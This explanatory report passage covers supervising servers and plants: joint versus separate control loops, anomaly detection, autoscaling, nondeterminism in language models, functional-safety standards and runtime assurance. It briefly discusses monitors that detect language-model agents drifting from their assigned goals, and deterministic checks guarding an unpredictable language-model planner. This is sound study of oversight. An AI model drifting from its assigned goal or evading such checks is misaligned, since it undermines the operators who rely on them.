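The researchers then compared two controllers under the heavy workload. One used separate proportional-integral loops, which adjusted the timeout based only on the error in processor use and the connection limit based only on the error in memory use. The other calculated both settings from both errors. The predicted settling times were almost equal, at 92 seconds for the separate loops and 91 for the joint controller. Settling time was one of the four properties that the IBM group designed for.

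The separate loops worked surprisingly well. When the memory loop changed the connection limit, processor use dipped, and the processor loop corrected it. The table of lasting effects shows that the connection limit affects both signals but the timeout barely affects memory use, which is why the disturbance doesn't travel back to the memory loop.

Control engineers have a measure for this, the relative gain. Let $g_{ij}$ be the lasting effect of setting $j$ on signal $i$, with each loop using the setting that has the same number as its signal. Then

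$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{g_{12}\,g_{21}}{g_{11}\,g_{22}}}$$

A $\lambda$ near 1 means each setting has about the same effect on its own signal whether or not the other loop is running. The joint model gives 0.96 for Apache. If the timeout had moved memory use as strongly as it moved processor use, $\lambda$ would have been about −9. A negative value means switching on one loop reverses the effect of the other loop's setting, so separate controllers would probably have failed.

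The joint controller kept both signals and both settings steadier, which the study shows in graphs but doesn't quantify. Some of the improvement may have come from the design method, which let the researchers make the joint controller react gently. A companion paper, *MIMO Control of an Apache Web Server* by Gandhi, Tilbury and colleagues, describes an earlier joint controller with gains calculated from a desired settling time and overshoot. It overreacted to random fluctuations and oscillated. The size of the gains therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between joint and separate control. Gain size also affected the separate loops. When Diao and colleagues made the memory loop's gains 20 times larger, the connection limit swung widely and made both signals oscillate.

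The gentler joint controller also coped with the light workload without being redesigned, although the model's predictions were poor under that workload. The researchers did not report the same test for the separate loops.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Suppose that a server's traffic and processor use normally rise and fall together, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be their distances from their averages, in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance $D$ measures how unusual the combination is:

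$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

If traffic and processor use are both 2 standard deviations above average, $D^2$ is 4.2, which is typical of a busy hour. If traffic is 1.5 standard deviations below average while processor use is 1.5 above, $D^2$ is 45. When normal readings follow a bell curve, their $D^2$ exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time, so something other than visitors is probably using the processor. Separate rules that trigger only when one of the signals moves 3 standard deviations from its average would miss this.

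*Correlating instrumentation data to system states* (Cohen, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2004), a study from HP Labs and Duke University, suggests that combinations of metrics matter on realistic systems. The researchers recorded 124 metrics from an online shop whose web server, application server and database each ran on a separate machine. They labelled each interval by whether the average response time stayed within the promised limit, and had a program learn which metrics and thresholds went with violations. Combinations predicted violations significantly better than single metrics, and three to eight metrics were usually enough. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of healthy intervals recognised, was typically 90% to 95%. The useful metrics changed with the conditions, so no simple rule such as "watch processor use" would have done as well. The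 load was synthetic, and the researchers stress that they found correlations, not causes, and had not shown that a program could safely act on them.

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) compared the two approaches more directly, in a simulation of language-model agents. The monitor combined more than ten metrics into five scores, for areas such as safety and cost. The table gives the results, averaged over ten runs, for agents that drifted from their assigned goal.

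| Method | Time to detect | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold for each metric | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving average for each score | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Joint distance alone | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| Moving averages and joint distance | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

The joint distance alone did no better than separate moving averages. The strong result in the last row is hard to explain. In the published algorithm either test can raise an alarm, which should bring alarms sooner but can't produce fewer false alarms than either test alone, unless the thresholds also changed. The table also puts the time saved over fixed thresholds at 6.7 seconds, while the text gives 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the types of fault. These results are weak evidence for combining the two methods.

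There is better evidence against an advantage from reading signals together. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026) examined eight public datasets from water plants, spacecraft, computer servers and observations of the sun in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*. For each of 373 labelled anomalies, they checked whether any signal had moved more than 3 standard deviations from its recent normal level, and whether the correlations between signals had changed. None of the anomalies showed up only in the correlations. When they varied the thresholds, even the most extreme choice yielded only 34 that did.

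The check for single signals is easy to pass, because it requires only one extreme reading on one signal. With 38 independent signals that follow a bell curve, about one moment in ten contains such a reading by chance, so a long healthy stretch would usually pass too. But on six of the eight collections, at least half of the anomalies had a deviating signal for 89% to 100% of their duration, far more than chance would produce.

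Pinet and colleagues also built artificial recordings in which every signal looked normal and only the relation between signals changed. A simple joint detector scored 0.97 on one kind of change and 0.84 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.57 and 0.50 when it treated each signal separately. They then made a joint version of a leading detector that reads signals separately. The joint version had no measurable gain on seven of the real collections, and on one collection of water data its score on a stricter scale fell from 0.62 to 0.08.

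Joint detectors can therefore find faults that show only as a pattern across signals, but the standard test recordings don't seem to contain any. Real systems may still have such faults, but people can easily miss them when labelling because they don't show on any single graph. So Pinet and colleagues limit their conclusion to the benchmarks.

*Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares ten detectors on four of the same collections and one other. No approach was best on all five. A new detector that models the relations between signals was narrowly the best on two, but it had a clearer lead when the researchers added noise, removed signals or shifted them in time. If that result holds up, reading signals together may help more when sensors fail than when they all work.

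A designer can also combine several tests on a single signal. Sheela and Dey (2026), in *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection*, tested one measure of network traffic for changes in its average, spread, overall shape and extremes, and raised an alarm if any of the four tests fired. On 3,672 generated signals, the tests together detected 91.54% of the changes, with false alarms on 1.23% of unchanged signals. Only one test reacted to changes in shape alone, and it caught 71% of them. Accepting an alarm from any test normally adds together the false alarms from all of them. Sheela and Dey avoided this by adding a 20% margin to each threshold and requiring two alarms in a row. But they generated exactly the four kinds of change that their tests look for, so changes in real traffic would probably be harder to detect.

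All these scores measure whether a detector detects trouble. An alarm on latency alone would go off for both an overload and a failed database, so adding a traffic reading would not improve its score. But a supervisor needs that reading to choose the right action.

### Deciding how many servers to run

Given several metrics, the standard Kubernetes autoscaler calculates how many copies of an application to run for each one and uses the largest number, so it reacts to each signal separately. Other autoscalers can resize the copies or add machines at the same time, and *An SLO Driven and Cost-Aware Autoscaling Framework for Kubernetes* (2025) criticises the lack of coordination between them.

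Two experiments with the same elaborate autoscaler, PBScaler, had opposite results. PBScaler starts work when responses are too slow, identifies which services are causing the delay, and searches for the number of copies that should fix it. Wang, Alam and Ullah (2026), in *ScaleBench*, tested it on a demonstration shop made of ten services, with 36 minutes of traffic modelled on Wikipedia's:

| Autoscaler | Requests slower than half a second |
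|---|---|
| Standard, 50% processor use as target | 1.00% |
| Standard, 80% processor use as target | 4.71% |
| PBScaler | 29.50% |

The 50% target was fast because it ran more copies than the 80% target. PBScaler also ran many copies, but they did not reduce the delay. In *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling*, however, Dashtbani and Tahvildari (2025) found that PBScaler had the best response times over ten hours of traffic recorded during the 1998 World Cup, while the standard autoscaler broke its response-time limit 1,563 times. They had first changed the application because some important services were not ready for autoscaling. Each study used one workload, and the two differed in application, hardware and preparation. Together they suggest that a more complete diagnosis helps only if it is right for the application.

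The choice of signal can matter as much as the number of signals. Under bursts of traffic, *SLO-Scaler* (2026) had a violation rate of 6.7%, which was 56% lower than the standard autoscaler's (implying a rate of about 15%) and 43% lower than that of an autoscaler driven by request rate (about 12%). Switching from one signal to another therefore seems to account for a good part of the improvement. The rest can't be credited to joint reading alone, because SLO-Scaler also adds forecasts and a search for bottlenecks.

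ByteDance's experience is the best case for one well-chosen signal. Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Chaos*, manage the machines that run the company's language models. One pool of machines reads the users' prompts and another writes the answers, and if either pool is too small the other sits idle. The researchers replayed eight hours of real traffic and tried eight signals, each on its own:

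- The number of tokens processed per second followed the load closely in both pools.
- Processor use was a fair guide for the reading pool but a useless one for the writing pool, where it stayed high even when there was little work.
- Latency stayed flat until the load was high and then shot up. The delay before the first token made a particularly poor signal, because the autoscaler added too many machines and then had to keep correcting itself.

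ByteDance sizes both pools from the writing pool's tokens per second, using a ratio that engineers find beforehand by load testing. The system runs on tens of thousands of graphics processors, and services that used it had utilisation 26.6 percentage points higher than services without autoscaling. It adjusts the two pools together but relies mainly on one signal. The ratio accounts for how the pools interact, and it works because the mix of long and short prompts within a service stays fairly stable. If prompts suddenly became much longer, the reading pool would need more machines, and the writing pool's speed alone might not reveal it. The best ratio varied from one reading machine for every five writing machines to nine for every one, so a wrong ratio could leave a pool far too small or too large. ByteDance also watches latency when it removes machines, and puts them back if responses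 slow down.

### What a joint reading costs

A joint model needs more data than reacting to each signal separately. Ten signals have 45 pairwise correlations to estimate, and Cohen and colleagues' 124 metrics have 7,626. Reducing the list to eight metrics leaves 28, but someone has to choose the right eight and recheck the choice after the system changes. Cohen and colleagues proposed relearning the model periodically, which requires enough new examples of violations.

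Correlated signals can also make a supervisor too confident. In the earlier Bayesian example, the long queue did this by repeating what latency had already shown. Cohen and colleagues' model reduces this problem by letting each metric depend on one other metric as well as on the state, but it can't remove the problem if three or four signals all reflect the same burst of traffic.

A mistake also spreads further when signals are read together. In the Apache study, a broken memory sensor would have directly affected only one of the separate loops, but the joint controller would have used its readings to calculate both settings. A supervisor that infers a state is even more vulnerable, because all its actions depend on one label. Separate rules, however, can each respond correctly to their own signal and still work against one another. For example, one may add web servers to reduce latency while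 another acts to protect an overloaded database.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies changes only the state layer. *Taming the Chaos* compares single signals, the Apache study has no named states, and PBScaler differs from the standard autoscaler in almost every part. *AAPA* (2025) comes closer because it compares an autoscaler that first classifies the workload with a forecaster that treats all workloads alike. But that autoscaler identifies the type of workload, not the condition of the system, such as degraded or recovering.

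A clean test would run three supervisors on the same web service and database, with the same signals and actions. The first would act on each signal separately, using that signal's own thresholds. The second would infer a state from all the signals and look up the action for that state in a table. The third would use the same table but receive the true state from the experimenter. The gap between the second and third would measure the harm from wrong diagnoses, and the gap between the first and third would show how much the table could gain if every diagnosis were right. All three would need the same hysteresis and dwell time, because those alone can make a system steadier, and the same number of tuning trials on the same practice faults.

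The faults should include overloads, database failures, harmless bursts, faults that show only as a pattern, and at least one kind absent from practice. Every supervisor would face each fault under the same recorded traffic. The main measure should be failed or slow requests, because in SRE-Marathon diagnosis scores were a poor guide to users' experience. If supporters of joint reading are right, the second supervisor should gain most where overloads and database failures produce the same latency. If critics are right, the second supervisor should gain little there and lose on the unfamiliar faults.

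The test would have to be larger than most of those described here. Suppose the difference in slow requests between two supervisors varies from fault to fault with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 15}{5}\right)^2 \approx 71$$

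faults. Simulated federated learning would be a cheaper place to start, because Shepherd and colleagues could run their untested trust loop with its three states switched on and off, and keep the clients, signals and exclusion rules the same.

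## Do safety-critical systems need deterministic decision logic?

The experiment just described would show which supervisor works better on average, but a good average is not enough for equipment that can injure people. Before a plant switches such a system on, its engineers have to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose. An independent assessor usually has to accept it.

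The usual argument for the deterministic, bounded logic that Shepherd and colleagues recommend goes like this:

1. A safety case must show how the system behaves in every relevant condition.
2. Engineers can show this only if the system repeats its behaviour, chooses from a finite set of actions and responds within a known time.
3. Small rule-based logic meets these requirements, and large learned models do not.
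4. Decisions in a safety-critical system should therefore come from small rule-based logic.

The second and third steps bundle together several properties, and a system can have some of them without the others.

### Four separate properties

Decision logic is deterministic if the same input and internal state always produce the same output. It is bounded if it chooses from a limited set of actions and answers before a deadline. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, gives the example of software that must shut down a reactor within 500 milliseconds of detecting high pressure. Software that averaged 200 milliseconds would still fail that requirement if one response in a thousand took two seconds. Logic is understandable if a person can work out from the design what it will do and why.

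| Decision logic | Deterministic | Bounded in action | Bounded in time | Understandable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table with an entry for every case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained neural network that picks one of five commands | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that searches for the best plan, however long it takes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rule that picks one of two healthy pumps at random | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
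| Language model that may write any command | Usually not | No | No | No |

The neural network in the second row resembles a real design. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues examined 45 small networks for an experimental system that keeps drones from colliding. Each network chooses among five pieces of advice, such as "turn left strongly". Nobody can read the reasons for a choice from the network's weights, but the researchers proved that some of the networks had certain safety properties and found a counterexample to one property. Engineers can sometimes verify logic they don't understand. However, each network had only 300 hidden units, and some proofs took hours, so the method does not extend to a language model with billions of weights.

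### What counting buys

Take a supervisor with three states and three yes/no signals: high errors, high latency and a long queue. The signals have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so the supervisor can face 3 × 8 = 24 cases. An invented rule for all of them fits in a small table, which gives the next state:

| Present state | No signal high (1 combination) | One signal high (3) | Two or three high (4) |
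|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Normal | Degraded |
| Degraded | Recovering | Degraded | Degraded |
| Recovering | Normal | Recovering | Degraded |

A reviewer can confirm in a few minutes that every case has exactly one outcome, that the service never jumps straight from degraded to normal, and that it always returns to normal after two quiet minutes. The reviewer can also find a fault in the middle row, which keeps the service degraded permanently if the latency sensor breaks and always reads high. The trust loop's pseudocode has a similar fault that can leave clients excluded.

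Checking 24 cases also covers every possible history. Ten minutes of readings can arrive in 8¹⁰ sequences, more than a billion. But the supervisor stores only its current state, so each sequence is a chain of steps the reviewer has already checked.

Ten signals give 3,072 cases, and twenty give about 3.1 million, which is too many to check by hand, though a computer still can. A dwell time adds a counter to the internal state, and a counter with five values multiplies the number of cases by five. For comparison, a decision in POLARIS, the language-model system that managed a simulated website, took at least 8,000 input tokens. If each token can be any of 100,000, there are 10⁴⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of that length. Nobody can check them one by one, and a language model has no short table of states that would make most of them equivalent.

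The check covers only the table. It doesn't show that the latency sensor is accurate or that the action for "degraded" helps.

### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ that could come next, and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature setting. The program normally picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. Developers usually build in this randomness on purpose, as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), points out. As the temperature approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets all the probability, so a model at temperature zero should always answer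 the same prompt in the same way, but in practice it often doesn't.

Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab explained the main reason in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

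A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its graphics processors split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The model's token scores therefore shift very slightly depending on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

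The team gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. When the team rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change also made the model slower, and in a test with a smaller model, it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

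A company that runs its own model can therefore get repeatable answers if it accepts slower responses. It can record the prompt behind a bad decision and replay it, which is useful after an accident. A company that rents a model from a provider has less control, because the provider may change the servers or the model.

### Repeatable but unpredictable

Repeatability helps with inputs that engineers have already tested. A safety case must also cover untested inputs, so engineers need to infer how the system will handle those from its behavior in tests. If a rule reports trouble when latency exceeds 500 milliseconds, engineers who test it at 412 milliseconds also know what it will do at 413. With a language model, they would have to test 413 as well. Live readings hardly ever repeat exactly, and a prompt with ten three-digit readings has 10³⁰ possible versions, so a guarantee that identical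 prompts produce identical outputs will rarely apply to the next prompt.

A checksum, a short code calculated from a file to detect changes, is an extreme case of a deterministic result that is hard to predict. The same file always gives the same checksum, but if a single letter changes, nobody can guess the new checksum without calculating it.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) draws the same distinction. It is the Indian edition of TR 5469, a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. The report notes that people often call the outputs of AI systems non-predictable "although the algorithm itself is deterministic". It also describes attacks in which a sticker on an object, or a change too small for a person to notice, makes an image classifier give a completely different answer, a mistake the classifier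 would repeat every time.

### What the current safety standard asks for

Functional safety is the engineering of functions that keep equipment from hurting people, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. Its general international standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that acts only on rare demands, the average failure rate must be below one in 100 demands for SIL 2 and below one in 10,000 for SIL 4.

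The standard supports much of what Shepherd and colleagues assert. In its guide for assessors, the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, tells them to look for software with no stored state or a limited number of states, checked for completeness against the requirements. It also lists a guaranteed maximum cycle time and memory allocated in advance. These techniques matter most at SIL 3 and SIL 4, though the association considers them useful at every level.

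The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, has a single line on AI in its table of software design techniques, under the heading "fault correction". According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a chipmaker's blog post, the standard rates AI "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but developers can still use it if they justify doing so. Lundteigen also writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI, which is stricter than a "not recommended" rating.

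Dynamic reconfiguration has the same rating as AI. It means rearranging software on the remaining hardware after a fault to keep the system working, which is a central purpose of the third view's MAPE-K manager. The standard therefore advises against some kinds of self-management at SIL 2 and above even if every rule in the manager is deterministic.

Lundteigen gives four reasons why AI fits the 2010 edition badly. The training data take the place of an explicit specification, so nobody can check the software against one. Engineers can't review a trained model for design faults as they would review code. The model is too complex to understand. It may also behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance declines over time. None of these reasons depends on randomness, so they would all apply to a deterministic neural network.

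### The newer documents on AI

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and monitoring. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. A simple linear formula with weights chosen by an engineer can be class I, while a deep neural network is more likely to be class II or III.

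The report combines these classes with levels of use. The most demanding level covers AI that can make decisions automatically inside a safety function. Lower levels cover AI that only diagnoses faults, AI that developers use as a tool, and AI outside the safety function that still affects it indirectly. At the lowest level, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that the AI can't affect it. The classification requires learning to finish during development at every level except the lowest, where a system may go on learning in service.

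This matters for federated learning, where training may continue as long as the factories operate. If the shared model helped decide when to stop a dangerous machine, engineers would have to freeze each version and test it before use, even if the loop supervising its training were deterministic. If the model only suggested when to order spare parts, and nothing it did could affect the safety function, training could continue.

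TR 5469 also assesses whether each technique in the 2010 edition suits AI. It lists a guaranteed response time as applicable, which makes sense because a neural network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. It lists limited-state design as inappropriate, so the case-by-case check from the 24-case example is not available for AI.

A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly finished. Voting on its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. An earlier draft scope, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies the standard to class I, and to class II in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC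 TS 22440. According to IEC, the new edition's software part will have a separate annex of guidance on data-driven systems.

TS 22440 will set requirements for the subject of TR 5469. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry at the German standards body, lists three uses that the first part of TS 22440 covers: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples and was still a committee draft in April 2026. Although the texts are unfinished, the rules are clearly moving from general advice against AI to conditions on particular kinds and uses of it. It is less clear whether developers can meet those conditions. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question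 how anyone can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical applications.

### European law and the agencies' guidance

Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but the European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation is binding and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. If a machine's safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must involve an outside body in certifying it. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. None of these rules requires the system to produce the same output whenever it receives the same input.

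CISA published its guidance in December 2025 with other US agencies and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. They consider the models unreliable, in particular because they tend to invent plausible but false information. This objection would also apply to a deterministic model that repeated the same false statement every time.

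CISA and its partners are more open to other kinds of machine learning, such as small pre-trained models that run on a machine's local controller to detect anomalies or help keep the machine in a known safe state. But they advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices and because AI may respond too slowly. They also advise setting thresholds for returning to a system without AI. They distinguish between AI systems by function and reliability, and don't require the systems to be deterministic.

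### Deterministic rules can be reliably wrong

When a deterministic system makes the same mistake every time, safety engineers call it a systematic failure. IEC 61508 defines this as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the procedures can remove.

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, ran guidance software from the slower Ariane 4. The new rocket's sideways speed produced a number too large for the 16 bits that the program allowed, and the active guidance computer shut down. The backup could not take over because it had been running the same program and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the launch sequence. A backup computer running the same program protects against a random fault in one computer, but not against a mistake in the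 program they share.

The 24-case table could fail this way too. If the service starts returning wrong answers quickly and without error messages, all three signals stay low and the supervisor reports that everything is normal. The table would still pass every check, because its author did not anticipate this kind of fault.

Supporters of deterministic logic reply that such failures are easier to fix. The Ariane investigators could reproduce the chain of events in ground simulations and trace it to one conversion in the program. If a decision program goes wrong in 1% of runs under the same conditions, an engineer who tests each of the 24 cases once will probably miss the fault. A 95% chance of seeing it, whichever case it affects, requires 299 runs of each case, or 7,176 in all. GPT-4o-mini recovered from the reactor's stuck valve in four of ten runs, which shows that such variation can be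 much larger than 1%.

Supporters of deterministic logic can also reply that rules allow a default. A plant's logic can shut the process down whenever the readings match no case that its designers considered. This protects against some unforeseen conditions without having to diagnose them. It works only if the condition produces readings that match none of the expected cases and if stopping is safe, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight.

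Learned models may do no better in unforeseen conditions. Claude Code, for example, struggled with the new kinds of fault in SREGym.

### Random choices can be safe

Let $S(s)$ be the set of actions that are safe in condition $s$. A program that always chooses from $S(s)$ is safe however it chooses. For example, if two pumps are healthy and either can carry the load, choosing between them at random does no harm.

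Randomness can even prevent failures. Suppose 1,000 programs lose their connection to a server at the same moment. If they all follow a deterministic rule and retry exactly one second later, the server gets 1,000 requests at once and may fail again. If each program instead waits a random time of up to ten seconds, the server gets about 100 requests per second. Google's engineers recommend random delays between retries for this reason.

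Knowing $S(s)$, the set of safe actions in condition $s$, is the hard part, because someone has to work out the set for each condition and the program has to recognise the condition correctly. The set may also depend on recent events. For example, a supervisor that chose between two pumps at random every minute, with equal probability, would switch pumps about 30 times an hour, which could wear out the motors even though each choice is safe by itself. The argument for determinism is therefore an argument for knowing the safe set reliably. A separate checker could supply that knowledge, and the planner would then not need to be predictable.

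### Statistics instead of enumeration

The first step of the argument, that a safety case must cover every relevant condition, also asks for more than the standards do. They require tolerable risk, and IEC 61508 already treats random hardware failures as probabilities. Someone could try to make a statistical case for a learned controller in the same way. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, then with 95% confidence its probability of failure is below about

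$$p = \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a system fails on fewer than one in 100 demands takes about 300 tests, and showing that it fails on fewer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A simulator could run that many. TR 5469 lists this kind of probabilistic testing as applicable to AI.

A function that has to work continuously needs a much longer test. SIL 2 allows it less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so a test without failures would have to last about three million hours, or more than 340 years. Simulation can shorten this, but engineers then have to show that the simulator reproduces the real plant closely enough. The tests must also represent the conditions the system will meet, including rare ones that may be missing from the records. Retraining changes the controller, so the old tests no longer count in full. These problems explain why engineers value a design they can enumerate,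 but enumeration isn't the only possible evidence.

### Learned controllers in industrial service

Some companies have let learned controllers run real equipment for years. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind described one that adjusts the cooling of Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how each possible combination of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the one predicted to use the least energy while satisfying a set of safety constraints. It discards actions whose effects it can't predict confidently. The local control system checks the chosen actions again, and operators can switch back to ordinary rule-based control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, as the system collected more data.

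In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Jerry Luo, Cosmin Paduraru and colleagues tested a learned controller on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings. It used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other.

In a harder test, Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let a reinforcement-learning program control a distillation process at a chemical plant for 35 days in early 2022. Distillation separates liquids by their boiling points. Workers had previously controlled this part of the plant by hand. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant, adopted the program permanently in 2023 after about a year of use. The companies reported stable product quality and steam use 40% lower than under manual control.

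These records show that a learned controller can run an industrial process for months and do it more efficiently than the method it replaced. They come mostly from the companies that built or sold the systems, which have less reason to publish failures. They are also short by the standards of functional safety. Even if nothing went wrong in those 35 days, or 840 hours, the formula above shows only that failures are rarer than about one in 280 hours. A full year without a failure would lower that limit to about one in 2,900 hours, or one every four months.

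The controllers don't need a record of millions of hours, because none of them is its plant's last protection. Google's controller works within constraints that other software enforces, and the chemical plant kept its interlocks, which stop equipment when a reading becomes dangerous. These examples are therefore evidence that a safety-critical plant doesn't need deterministic, understandable logic in every decision, but not that its emergency shutdown could do without it.

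### Using the model before the system runs

Another approach is to run the machine on deterministic logic written by a language model. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small sorting station with a conveyor, a robot arm and two sensors. Agents using the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro read a description of the task, wrote the control program, checked it and installed it on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

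The resulting program is a finite-state machine. When a sensor detects an object at the pickup point, the program stops the conveyor, waits for the object to settle and looks for a free storage place. If it finds one, it has the robot move the object there, then waits for the sensor to clear before restarting the conveyor. If every place is full, it keeps the conveyor stopped until a person intervenes. The language model doesn't take part in any of these decisions, so its delays and variable answers can't affect them.

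In a second trial, the agents added a camera that inspects each object. The design lets AI supply information while the machine runs, but the deterministic program must specify when to accept it, how long to wait, and what to do if it is late or invalid.

This arrangement gives up some of the fifth view's appeal. When something happens that the program doesn't cover, the language model can't respond on the spot, and the agents have to write, check and install a new version. The arrangement also doesn't guarantee that the program is correct. Liu and colleagues report weaknesses in how the agents diagnosed problems, how well engineers could trace the agents' design decisions, and the checks on physical behaviour. They tested whether the approach was feasible on one workstation and did not write a safety case. An assessor would still have to examine the program's cases as if a person had written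 it, but the program would at least be finite.

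## Can a deterministic check make an unpredictable planner acceptable?

A company could let a language model propose actions and have a small, fixed program decide which of them reach the equipment. Such a check can prevent a danger that engineers can define, measure and reverse in time. It can't make the model's choices good. Some recent results are easy to misread on this point.

### A complex program guarded by a simple one

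*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents a way to replace software safely in a running factory. It describes a plant whose researchers had demonstrated a better process, but the line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control program had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Majority voting among three computers doesn't solve this problem, because a new version on one computer is always outvoted by the other two, and a faulty new version on two computers outvotes the old one. The paper's alternative, the Simplex architecture, keeps a simple, trusted controller ready beside the complex one.

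*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one that it has proved correct. The fast program can only rearrange the items, so it can't lose or invent any. A checker then reads through the list once to confirm the order. If the order is wrong or the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

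Physical equipment is harder to guard, because a program often can't check whether a command is correct. In Simplex, a monitor instead checks whether a simple controller could recover from the state the command would produce. If it couldn't, the monitor rejects the command and hands control to the simple controller. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

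In a 1995 demonstration, Sha and colleagues balanced an upside-down pendulum with control software that the audience could rewrite while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. The researchers report that these changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Engineers now call this kind of arrangement runtime assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers it as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time.

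*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with a case from May 2016. A student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A program called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Since September 2014, the program has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's web page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, or 12 aircraft and 13 pilots according to the *Auto GCAS* page of its maker, Lockheed Martin.

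The complex controller in this case was a human pilot. The monitor doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers could replace the pilot with a neural network without repeating the monitor's safety proof.

The proof depends on the difference between an allowed state and a recoverable one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor has to act while the car still has room to brake.

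### When the monitor must act

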